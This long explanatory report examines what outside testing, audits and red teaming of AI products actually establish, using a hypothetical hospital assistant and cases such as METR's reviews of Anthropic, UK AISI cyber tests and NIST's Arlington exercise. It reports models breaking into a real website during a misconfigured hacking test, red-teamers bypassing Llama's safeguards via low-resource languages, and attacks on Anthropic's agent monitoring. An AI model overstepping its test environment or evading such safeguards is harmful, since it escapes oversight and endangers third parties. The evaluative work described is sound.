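IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* examined more than 1,000 pages of documents about a test of Evolv's scanner by NCS4, a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. IPVM alleges that Evolv paid for the work, set the criteria, heavily edited the final report and covered up failures, and that neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed the payment. NCS4 did test the scanner, but if the allegations are true, a school that trusted the university's name had no way to know how much control Evolv had over the report.

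In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv along with a settlement the company had signed. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the first count as alleging false and unsubstantiated claims about the scanner's effectiveness. All five commissioners voted to file the case. According to the FTC, the settlement restricts Evolv's claims about several subjects, including "testing, or the results of any testing".

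The Evolv case shows that a regulator can act against misleading product claims under ordinary advertising law without an agreed definition of testing. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The first count also concerned how well the scanner worked, so the case doesn't establish what a company may mean by "tested" or "concluded".

### Tested by NIST, but not certified

A government body can also run the tests itself without approving the product. NIST, for example, measures the accuracy of face recognition algorithms that developers submit. It counts false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

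Verihubs, an identity-checking company, says that NIST publishes these error rates but sets no pass mark and certifies nothing. A supplier that advertised a "NIST-certified" algorithm would therefore be claiming an approval that doesn't exist. A supplier could truthfully call any algorithm in the results "NIST-tested", including the worst one.

The programme's old name, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, may have added to the confusion because it sounds like a test that a vendor could pass. NIST has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers confirming identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers other image analysis. *Face Technology Evaluations* states that NIST made the change to clarify the scope and goals of its testing.

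A buyer can only use an error rate if they know how the system will use the algorithm. Suppose a false match occurs once in every 100,000 comparisons. A phone that compares a stranger's face with its owner's photograph would almost never unlock by mistake. But suppose a stadium compares each of 10,000 visitors with a list of 2,500 banned people. If errors are independent, each innocent visitor has a 2.5% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99999^2,500), so guards would stop about 250 innocent visitors. With 25 names on the list, they would stop two or three.

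NIST evaluates only the algorithm, but the stadium's results will also depend on its cameras and the rest of the system it buys. IPVM tested face recognition systems in realistic conditions and found that some did well with small watchlists but struggled with nearly 2,500 faces. Mert Karakaya of IPVM told Biometric Update that NIST's algorithm tests leave out complications like this. In a 2022 exercise, the US Department of Homeland Security found that most errors arise when a system captures the image, so a badly placed camera can spoil the results of an excellent algorithm.

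### Buying a red team

If the hospital hired its own red team instead of relying on the supplier's summary, it would have to judge the testers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a firm can test how an AI system behaves in real use or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which lists good and bad signs for buyers to look for in a supplier's methods, tools and threat models. The criteria treat simple chatbots separately from agents that use tools or work together, because a firm that is good at provoking rude answers from a chatbot may not know how to test an agent's permissions.

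A threat model describes who might cause harm, and how. CSET, a research group at Georgetown, examined 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation, and warns that a tool built for the wrong threat model can mislead its user. It gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing confidential information, which reveals little about whether the assistant might destroy a company's files while trying to help an ordinary employee.

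Dosewell's hospital faces the same choice. An attacker might want patients' records, while a tired parent might type "5" without saying whether that means millilitres or tablets. A packaged set of jailbreaks wouldn't include the parent's message. The hospital should list the failures it fears most before it asks for prices, and then ask each firm how it would look for them.

### What to put in the contract

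Test results also go out of date. Suppose Dosewell passes the hospital's test in January, and its maker switches it to a cheaper language model in March. Every document in the hospital's file would still be genuine, but the test results would describe a version the hospital no longer uses. Quarterly testing would not fully solve this, because an assistant that changes every week goes through about 13 versions between tests.

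AIUC suggested to the FSB that a bank should reconsider its evidence after certain changes, including a new model, new instructions or filters, new data sources, extra permissions, or a different group of customers. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in frequent testing, but the list is sensible. AIUC also recommends repeating only the affected tests where possible. If Dosewell's maker changed the drug database, the hospital would want new results on doses but wouldn't need another check on former employees' access.

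The contract could name the version the examiner tested and require notice before any change of this kind. It could also give the hospital the full red-team report, including the three faults the company hasn't fixed, and the right to switch Dosewell off if its error rate exceeds an agreed limit. Without such terms, the hospital might have no right to act on even excellent evidence.

Small hospitals might share the cost of testing. The FSB's draft guidance for financial institutions discusses pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier rely on the same work. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 300 questions and Dosewell answers all 3,000 without harmful advice. The result supports an average failure rate below 0.1% across the ten. But suppose one hospital had connected Dosewell to an old drug list, and its patients got harmful answers 0.5% of the time while patients at the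 other nine got none. The pooled test would still have a 22% chance of finding no harmful answers.

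## What AI developers claim after outside testing

The hospital can negotiate terms with Dosewell's maker, but neither has much influence over the developer of the language model Dosewell is built on. They have to rely on what that developer publishes, usually in a system card, a report released with the model. Suppose the system card states that an independent laboratory tested the model before release, and Dosewell's maker writes in its brochure that the product is "built on independently tested, safe AI". The developer's statement may be true, but the brochure's claim follows from it only with five more premises.

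### From "tested" to "safe"

The laboratory needs to have tested the version that Dosewell uses. A developer may give testers an early copy and then continue training the model, or release an update in spring and keep citing a test from the previous autumn.

The safeguards in the test must also match those in the product. Suppose the laboratory tested the model with the developer's own filters on, and Dosewell's maker then had some of them loosened so that patients could ask about overdoses. Even if the laboratory found no problems, its result would not cover Dosewell with the loosened filters.

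The testing laboratory also needs enough access and time to find a serious fault if there is one. A tester with internal records and two months can do more than one with a chat window and three days. For example, a tester who has time for only ten messages will miss a fault that appears only after forty.

Outside testing supports a developer's claim only if someone has set a criterion that fits the claim. A model could do perfectly on a laboratory's test of whether it would help make a weapon and still recommend twice the correct dose of a medicine for a child.

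The testing laboratory must also have been free to publish a bad result. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any single test has a 20% chance of missing. A developer that commissions five independent tests and chooses which report to release has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of receiving at least one report that misses the fault. A reader who sees only that report can't tell whether the developer commissioned one test or picked the best of five.

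If each of the five premises independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. If one fails, the model may still be safe, but the test no longer shows that it is.

The conditions of an outside test matter most when it finds no faults. A tester with two hours and a chat window may still find a real fault, but if the same tester finds nothing, almost nobody should feel reassured.

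### A tester that uses several labels

METR, an American non-profit, tests frontier models and examines the companies that build them. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023, when it became a separate organisation. METR's list of updates from June 2023 to November 2026 has 35 entries, and none contains the word "audit".

METR instead calls its tests of unreleased models "predeployment evaluations" and its critiques of companies' risk reports "external reviews". It uses "red-teaming" for attacks on the systems that monitor companies' own AI agents. In one such exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic advertised that METR had "red-teamed" the company, customers might well think METR had attacked the chatbot they use.

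The external reviews examine a developer's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion applied to future models within a stated scope, so anyone citing the review in support of a newer model would first have to check that the model fell within that scope.

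A reviewer can also accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

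METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated such work. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" are therefore both accurate. The agreement is more useful for judging whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, while the criticism is more useful for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report.

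Even a reviewer with private access may leave some questions unexamined. In the updated version of that review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

### Twice as fast, on well-specified tasks

METR had much more access for its next big project at Anthropic, which assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. But METR could not freely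 use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of this acceleration.

Readers can check some of this. They can see that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, which means Anthropic made between about 13 months' and almost three years' worth of progress in the last year. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. To explain the gap, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

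Readers can't check the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items include estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of research speed, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Taking METR's word for it is therefore riskier, since another expert might draw a different conclusion from the same figures.

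By comparison, redaction mattered little in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said none of it affected the conclusions. "Published with redactions" would describe both reports, so readers need to know what the tester removed and how much the conclusions depended on it.

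Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so this is not evidence of a bad result. But it left unanswered whether Anthropic keeps its promises about computing power for safety work.

News reports described the finding more broadly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and does not mention that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how well its benchmark figures reflect wider real-world ability.

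### What private access revealed

The strongest argument for this kind of restricted check comes from an Anthropic report that METR could read in both its public and private versions. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

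METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement that acceleration was below two was consistent with this number, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was clearly below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report did not give outsiders enough information to compare the models with the threshold.

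### Why developers hold evidence back

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let outsiders see the information and publish their own reasoned conclusions. By October 2026, the company had begun to carry out Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, and six METR employees had workspace and equipment there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

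In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

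The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a faster way to train models, publishing it could help competitors copy the method, which would be bad for Anthropic and perhaps for safety. It is a weaker reason for withholding the information from a reader who doesn't build models and can keep a secret. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A second team of experts there could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without releasing any figures.

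A second opinion would also help with doubts about METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence test for an accountant doing an audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

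METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. An accountancy firm would probably still have to keep someone in that position off the team.

Gyges published the essay in September, before METR's assessment came out. The assessment gives both sides some support. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to avoid. But Anthropic could cancel part of the work midway, and METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

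Developers have had more bargaining power over some outside checks than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company approved what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

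Safety during the test is another reason to limit access. CyberScoop reports that a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during a hacking evaluation by the security firm Irregular on July 29. The models broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles testers' requests for internet access. Such limits are reasonable, but testers should report them because a model may be less capable without internet access.

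### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents an outside test that supports an alarming claim, so the claim depends on fewer of the five premises. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. The institute had deliberately planted a weak route into an earlier range, The Last Ones, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy and had the design reviewed for security.

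OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed. If the runs were independent, the 12 successes put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

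OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The institute's test is mainly relevant to the second criterion, and the institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

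The AI Security Institute tested the models with their safeguards off, as is usual in a capability evaluation. In its account of an earlier cyber test, it explained that it does this to assess a model's maximum capability, which is what OpenAI's rating describes.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started like attackers who already had a foothold. This weakens the evidence that they can carry out a whole attack, which includes getting that first foothold. The next version of the range will test models separately with and without a foothold.

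The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a success shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test. A failure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Another outside test of GPT-6 Astra could sound reassuring. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top category, "Elite". A developer could truthfully report either "our model broke into the network in every completed run" or "our model solved no Elite challenges". The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

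### The product OpenAI sold

Customers can infer much less about the product. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that "these results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged".

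The simulated company also had no security staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the model would have avoided detection or how much damage it could have done before someone stopped it. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

Someone would have to run a safeguard evaluation on the public version to find out whether it is safe. The break-ins make that evaluation more important, because getting past a model's filters matters more when the model can break into a hardened network. OpenAI's claim that people can safely use GPT-6.2 Astra depends heavily on filters and vetting that were left out of the test that produced the break-ins.

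### "Meets", "supports" and "agrees"

OpenAI and Anthropic have used outside checks to support different kinds of claim. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. In the system card for GPT-6.2, published on November 17, it stated that the models meet the threshold. OpenAI had moved from describing the evidence to drawing a conclusion about the model. The outside result then supported the conclusion that the model is dangerous without its safeguards.

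In its risk reports, Anthropic mostly argues that risk is low, and METR says in its reviews whether it agrees. One successful break-in can show that a model is capable. A claim that risk is low is harder for an outside reviewer to support, because no single test can show that a catastrophe is unlikely, and the reviewer has to consider every serious way the company might be wrong.

| Outside check | What the tester could use | Verdict | Limit that the tester disclosed |
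|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February risk report | The report and some private material | Agrees that risk is very low, but finds the evidence inadequate | Didn't review whether Anthropic should have left out private evidence |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress on well-specified tasks has probably doubled in speed | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
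| AI Security Institute on the Astra models | The models with cyber safeguards off | Results support the Critical rating | Results don't apply to public use |

None of the three checks is an audit as accountants use the word. Anthropic calls METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "evaluators", so it is unclear whether hiring any of them would meet the requirement to hire an external auditor by December 31.

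OpenAI could describe the British test accurately in two sentences: "The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of this model could break into a hardened simulated network with our cyber safeguards turned off. It did not test the safeguards on the version you are buying." If Dosewell's maker built on that model, it could claim even less from the test, because the institute never asked the model about any medicine.

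## Official glossaries and technical standards

Whether METR could serve as Anthropic's external auditor depends on the definition of "audit". NTIA defines an audit as an independent evaluation against transparent criteria, so METR might qualify. An accountant would require much more. Several official bodies have tried to settle what such terms mean, but they worked separately and used different methods.

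### Collecting, choosing and writing

NIST mostly collected existing definitions for its AI glossary. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, describe how the agency drew them from standards, journals, textbooks, dictionaries and websites, allowing up to five for each term. They wanted to make readers aware of a word's different meanings and deliberately did not pick a correct one. But 293 of the 511 terms have only one definition, which a reader could easily mistake for the one NIST considers correct. On its *Glossary* page, NIST calls the collection a beta version and promises a final release later.

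The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, wanted one definition per term. For the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023, experts put European and American definitions in adjacent columns, then chose one or combined them. Combining them sometimes produced errors. The European definition of "adversarial machine learning" described an input designed to fool a model, and the American one described the study of attacks and defences. The combined definition included inputs "purposely designed to make a mistake in its predictions", although the model makes the mistake, not the input. After a round of public comments, the experts removed inputs from the definition and kept the field of study.

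For its 2024 report on AI accountability, NTIA used existing government or consensus definitions where it could find them, and otherwise relied on research and comments it received. It took its definition of "red-teaming" from Executive Order 14110 and put together its own definition of "audit".

### The entries compared

| | Audit | Evaluation | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Four definitions, all requiring independence | Finding how far something meets its criteria, or assessing its value | In a separate security glossary: structured testing to find flaws in an AI system |
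| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | Defines "auditability", a system's ability to undergo assessment | Finding how far something meets its criteria | Not among its measurement terms |
| NTIA | An independent evaluation against transparent criteria | An umbrella word that includes audits | Structured testing to find flaws, usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods |
| ISO/IEC | Gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets set requirements | The same two meanings as NIST's | Planned for a standard now in preparation |

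NIST gives four definitions of "audit", taken from software engineering, the FDA, NASA and a United Nations glossary for laboratories. All four require an independent examination, but they differ on what the auditor examines. The FDA's definition covers records and data security, so an auditor who followed it could approve Dosewell's logs without reading any of its medical advice.

NTIA and ISO/IEC disagree about how audits relate to conformity assessments. NTIA considers an audit broader than a conformity assessment, because an auditor may also judge how trustworthy a system is, regardless of what its maker claims. ISO and IEC treat auditing as one of several methods used in a conformity assessment. A buyer who asks for "a conformity assessment, including any audits" is following ISO and IEC's usage, which might confuse a supplier who uses NTIA's definitions.

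NTIA also calls an audit an "assurance tool" and, for ease of reading, includes audits in the umbrella term "evaluations". The two statements are compatible, because NTIA uses "assurance" for the justified confidence that such work produces. But NTIA requires audits to be independent and doesn't require the same of other evaluations, so readers who see "evaluations" in its report have to work out from the context whether a company's own staff could do them.

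The council's definition of "evaluation" requires criteria, and nobody set any for the pharmacy exam on which Dosewell's model scored 91%. The council defines a test as determining a characteristic or evaluating performance by a set procedure, so the exam was a test but probably not an evaluation, which would surprise most machine learning researchers. NIST itself uses the word more loosely in its ARIA programme, where evaluation has three levels: confirming what a model can do, red teaming, and studying its good and bad effects in regular use. An evaluator could do all three without deciding in advance what counts as good enough.

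NIST's computer security glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* with the executive order's opening words about structured testing for flaws. It omits the order's sentence about dedicated teams and adversarial methods, so the definition no longer involves an adversary. The same glossary defines a "red team" as a group authorised to imitate an adversary, so a company could apparently do AI red-teaming without a red team. The order is no longer in force, but both agencies' glossaries still use its wording.

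### Agreement by copying

NIST, the council and ISO/IEC define "evaluation" in nearly the same words. NIST credits its entry to an ISO/IEC vocabulary for software engineers. In the council's list, the European column is blank for "evaluation", "test", "verification" and "validation". The experts adopted the American definitions, which they credited to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Reva Schwartz, who co-wrote the guide to NIST's glossary, was also one of the experts who prepared the council's second edition. The matching entries show that definitions are easily adopted, but they are weak evidence that European and American engineers had meant the same thing.

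Experts from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council invited comments on the first edition in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the council took as a sign of emerging consensus on them. The lack of comments could equally mean that few people had read those entries, or that nobody expected them to matter.

The council had also set aside words that legislators were still defining, so as not to interfere. This was probably wise, but it postponed agreement on the words with the most legal weight. Neither "audit" nor "red teaming" is among the 13 terms the second edition added or the 24 it amended.

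Companies copy definitions too. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, credits NIST's collection as the source of many of the new AI definitions in its *Glossary additions*. It copied most of them word for word but altered some, for instance by removing language specific to the US government. A hospital that compared a HITRUST document with NIST's might therefore find slightly different definitions of the same word, credited to the same source.

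Even agreed definitions may change. The council's list has included definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation since 2023, and NIST staff helped write the second edition. But NIST revisited those definitions in August 2026 with its draft TEVV-Athlon framework.

### Thirty people try out NIST's categories

Glossary writers mainly compare texts, but a red-team exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024 tested whether people could use some official terms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise at a security conference with a US government partner that the paper doesn't name. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a 2025 Wired investigation, reports that the exercise was part of NIST's ARIA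 programme.

The organisers chose the red team through an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, produce nonsensical travel plans or reveal the endings of films and television programmes. The 30 with the highest scores went to Arlington. One of them has a humanities doctorate, according to the blog post *Red Teaming 2*.

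In Arlington the 30 split into two teams and attacked systems from four companies that had applied to take part. The targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The teams tried to provoke behaviour in six risk categories taken from NIST's AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI. They also judged how useful each category was for red teaming.

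The Decoder reports that participants found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also found some of NIST's categories too vaguely defined to be useful, but The Decoder doesn't name those categories.

For example, one risk they tested for was an unhealthy emotional bond between a user and an AI tool. Suppose a lonely patient says goodnight to Dosewell every evening, and Dosewell replies warmly. One tester might record a violation, while another might consider the reply polite. Both would understand the category, but neither could tell from its name which replies count as violations.

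The organisers could measure this kind of vagueness by giving the same 100 transcripts to two testers working separately and counting how often they agree. If each tester marked half the transcripts as violations at random, they would agree on about 50. Agreement on only 55 would therefore mean that the category gave them almost no help, while agreement on 95 would suggest that it was clear. Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor The Decoder gives such a figure. The organisers also needed to guard against finding what they expected, since they designed the exercise partly in response to criticism that popular lists of risks are too general for most red teaming.

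The full report might answer these questions, but the government never published it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant confirms this and notes that the date was January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. Several people told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

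The political explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on anonymous sources. A former NIST employee told Wired that such studies had been very difficult to publish under President Biden too. The government also published some of the programme's work. In November 2025 NIST released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on a related pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot covered meal plans, travel and television spoilers, which are less likely to embarrass a government than instructions for joining a terrorist group.

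Whatever the reason, users of AI 600-1 lost the most practical part of the work, because a developer can't fix or avoid a vague category without knowing which one it is. An official vocabulary can also change for reasons unrelated to how well testers can apply it. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered changes to NIST's risk framework, including removing the terms "misinformation" and "climate change".

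### Standards in preparation

A technical standard can go further than a glossary by setting out how to do the work. Several standards and drafts now cover parts of AI testing.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts the rules for testing ordinary software to AI. Its overview, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025), applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, and adds detail where AI requires it.

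ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming, including definitions, the choice of risks and attacks, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. A joint group of AI and software engineering specialists is responsible for the project, which entered ISO's preparatory stage on April 15, 2025. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early status well before publication.

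Singapore proposed another part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that answer written prompts with text, as Dosewell does. It is also an approved work item, and its working group has prepared a draft. Part 8 builds on part 7, which doesn't exist yet. It treats red teaming as a way to assess quality, including safety. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* explained the term in the security profession's sense, as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks.

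In 2023, European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) unchanged as a European standard. National bodies in 34 countries, including the UK and Switzerland, must also adopt it. A newer European standard on AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, requires developers to test a system's security before release. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the standard covers misuse and attempts to extract sensitive information, and encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells AI red teaming, so it has a reason to emphasise that last point.

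Neither document automatically helps a company comply with the AI Act. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, but only if the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Complying with a European AI standard and complying with the AI Act are therefore separate claims, and a buyer should ask for evidence of each.

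### Who examines what

NIST's definition of AI red-teaming doesn't specify who the testers are, how long they have, which parts of the product they attack or who sees the results. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which came out of a workshop, likewise finds that the official definition leaves open what an exercise involves. Participants at a CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming uses adversarial methods, but they had no settled answer to what counts as breaking a model.

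It makes more sense to specify the team, the time and the access in a standard, a law or a contract than in the definition, which only needs to identify the kind of work. If "red teaming" meant at least 12 weeks of attacks on a live system, as it does for European banks under DORA, nobody could use the term for a two-day exercise in Arlington that found 139 weaknesses.

Part 7 could do some of this, but its stated scope is to provide guidance, which in ISO's documents means advice rather than requirements that a user must meet to conform. If the published text keeps to that scope, a supplier could say it followed ISO/IEC's advice on red teaming, but an examiner would have no requirements to check it against.

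### The case for slow agreement

The council's experts argue that shared terms give companies more legal certainty and make it cheaper to comply with different countries' rules. If Germany and Japan used the same definition and method for red teaming, Dosewell's maker could run one exercise for customers in both countries. The company may benefit more from an ordinary definition that both countries accept than from an excellent one used in only one of them.

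Broad participation also makes it harder for a company to write a standard that its own product already meets. According to SmartCitiesWorld, the meeting where Singapore presented its proposal was due to bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 AI experts. AIUC works much faster, but it also runs the tests for its own standard. Comments also catch mistakes, as the council's experts found with their adversarial inputs.

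This causes delay, and readers then have to pay for the documents. One online shop charges €167.40 for the 34-page ISO/IEC overview, and a reader who wants the underlying rules for software testing has to get those as well. The expense is more likely to matter to a small hospital trying to find out what its supplier's claim means than to a large AI developer. The hospital can read the scope of part 7 for free, but it won't learn from it how many testers to expect or what they should hand over.

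## Classifications of assessments and standard report formats

Several groups have tried to describe the assessments themselves rather than fix the meaning of each word. Some sort them into categories or levels, and one lists what examiners should report.

### Goal, breadth and independence

In a 2025 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Bogen criticizes the loose use of terms and proposes describing an assessment by its goal, the breadth of its questions and the independence of the examiner instead. The goal can be to inform people about a system's risks, to evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, to communicate its effects to the people concerned, or to get a company to change what it does.

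Assessments range in breadth from "exploratory" to "specific". In an exploratory check of Dosewell, patients might use the assistant for a month and report anything that went wrong. A "structured" check would work through a fixed list of harms, such as wrong doses, privacy breaches and discrimination. A "focused" check would study just one of these harms, perhaps by several methods. A specific check would test whether Dosewell meets a set requirement, such as no more than one dosage error per thousand answers.

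An assessment's independence is low when a company examines itself, medium when a credible outsider with little stake in the result does the work, and high only when nobody restricts what the examiners look into or how they describe their findings. Readers can judge the level by asking who chose the systems and the questions, and who controls publication. An outside firm's assessment can therefore be less independent than the term "third party" suggests.

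Bogen doesn't treat any position as best. A specific result is more likely to force a company to act, because a missed threshold is hard to dispute, but a broad search is more likely to turn up harms that nobody foresaw. Bogen also applies the four goals to laws and bills, finding, for example, that the VET AI Act, a proposed US law, aims to verify companies' claims through voluntary checks. This shows that one analyst can apply the scheme, but not that two analysts would classify the same check the same way.

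By September 2026, CDT was more concerned with what makes outside checks effective. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

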